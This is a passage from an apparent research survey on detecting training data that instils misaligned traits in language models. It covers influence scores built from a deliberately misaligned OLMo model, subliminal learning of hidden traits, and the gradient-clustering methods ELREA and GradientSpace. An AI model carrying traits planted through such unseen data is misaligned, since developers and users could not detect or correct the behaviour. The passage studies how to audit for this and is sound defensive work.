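The ranking also depends on the model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Scores from other models still helped to filter OLMo's data, but generally less than OLMo's own scores. Groups based on gradients may therefore have to be recomputed for each new model, and perhaps again during training, whereas an ordinary text encoder gives a text the same embedding whichever model will train on it.

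These influence scores also required a misaligned model. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo on the bad advice, had it answer 44 test questions and used the gradients of its answers as the target. They weighted each answer positively or negatively depending on how it compared with other answers to the same question, which cancels much of what the answers share. Using only half the questions for the target worked about as well, so the scores weren't just fitted to the test questions.

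### Subliminal data

Gradients ought to be most useful for subliminal learning, where the text shows no sign of the trait. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried three gradient-based methods on three models and found that they identified the responsible data in some settings, but not reliably. The researchers compared them with a strong baseline that looks for tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. This baseline needs access to those other teachers.

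Hadley and Gultepe (2026) are more optimistic in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They gave a teacher model a trait by adding a steering vector to its activations, and found that the gradients of the data it generated correlated with that vector. This suggests that the trait leaves a trace in the gradients. But an auditor who has only the data doesn't know the vector and would have to guess which trait to look for.

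### Clustering gradients without a target

All of these scores need target answers or a concept vector, so someone must already suspect the behavior. A developer who doesn't know what to look for could cluster the gradients instead and see which groups appear. Two systems do this, though they were built to improve performance rather than safety.

*Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (2025) introduces ELREA, which first trains one adapter on all the data. It uses that adapter's gradients to sort the examples into about eight to ten clusters, then trains another adapter on each cluster. For a new request, it compares the request's gradient with each cluster's centroid by cosine similarity and gives more weight to the adapters of the closest clusters.

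ELREA computes gradients from the instruction alone, both for new requests, which have no answer yet, and for training examples that include one. Two training examples with the same question therefore always end up in the same cluster, even if one answer is careful and the other careless. Like an encoder that reads only the questions, ELREA cannot isolate dispositions that appear only in the answers.

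GradientSpace, by Sridharan and colleagues, includes the answers. It works in three stages:

1. Train an adapter briefly on 5% of the data, so that the gradients reflect the kind of text involved.
2. Compute each example's gradient for the adapter's parameters, find the directions in which a sample of gradients varies most, and use k-means along those directions to choose the number of clusters and their starting centroids. Then assign the full dataset to the centroids in batches, updating them along the way.
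3. Train one adapter per cluster, along with a small router that reads a request and selects an adapter.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B with different groupings. The mixed dataset combines finance, children's stories, code and mathematics, and the other two contain only mathematics.

| Grouping | Mixed data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one adapter) | 48.1% | 47.6% | 28.4% |
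| Random clusters | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| Text embeddings | 53.3% | 53.1% | 32.9% |
| ELREA | 56.2% | 52.4% | 41.8% |
| GradientSpace | 59.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

Gradient clusters generally beat clusters of text embeddings here, by a wide margin on MATH. The comparison with random clusters is less clear. Sridharan and colleagues found that random clusters did worse than no clusters, while *Ensembles of Low-Rank Expert Adapters* (ELREA) reports that its advantage over random clusters was not always large. The results likely differ in part because GradientSpace's random clusters sent each request to a single adapter, while ELREA's combined several adapters, and combining adapters tends to help however the data is divided.

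Some clusters mixed subjects. One contained both code and finance, and its typical words included "function", "return", "price" and "calculate". Another combined mathematics with programming. Sridharan and colleagues also compared 500 pairs of sentences and found little correlation between embedding similarity and gradient similarity.

The text of a request was almost enough to identify its gradient cluster. GradientSpace's router, a small text encoder with one trained layer, selected the right cluster 99.4% of the time. Simply choosing the cluster with the closest average text embedding was right 95.1% of the time. Text similarity and gradient similarity may differ a lot for individual pairs of examples, but the clusters mostly follow something that an ordinary encoder can detect in the request. If careful and careless answers to similar questions had gone to different clusters, a router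 that saw only the questions could not have predicted the cluster this well. The datasets weren't built to contain both kinds of answer, so this doesn't rule out such a split in other data.

The four invented gradients suggest that clustering would have trouble separating careless examples from careful ones. K-means would split them into medicine and cooking, just as it did when the same numbers were embeddings. Scoring them against (0, 2) does separate careless from careful, but only because someone chose that target. A developer who has such a target can score every example directly and doesn't need the clusters.
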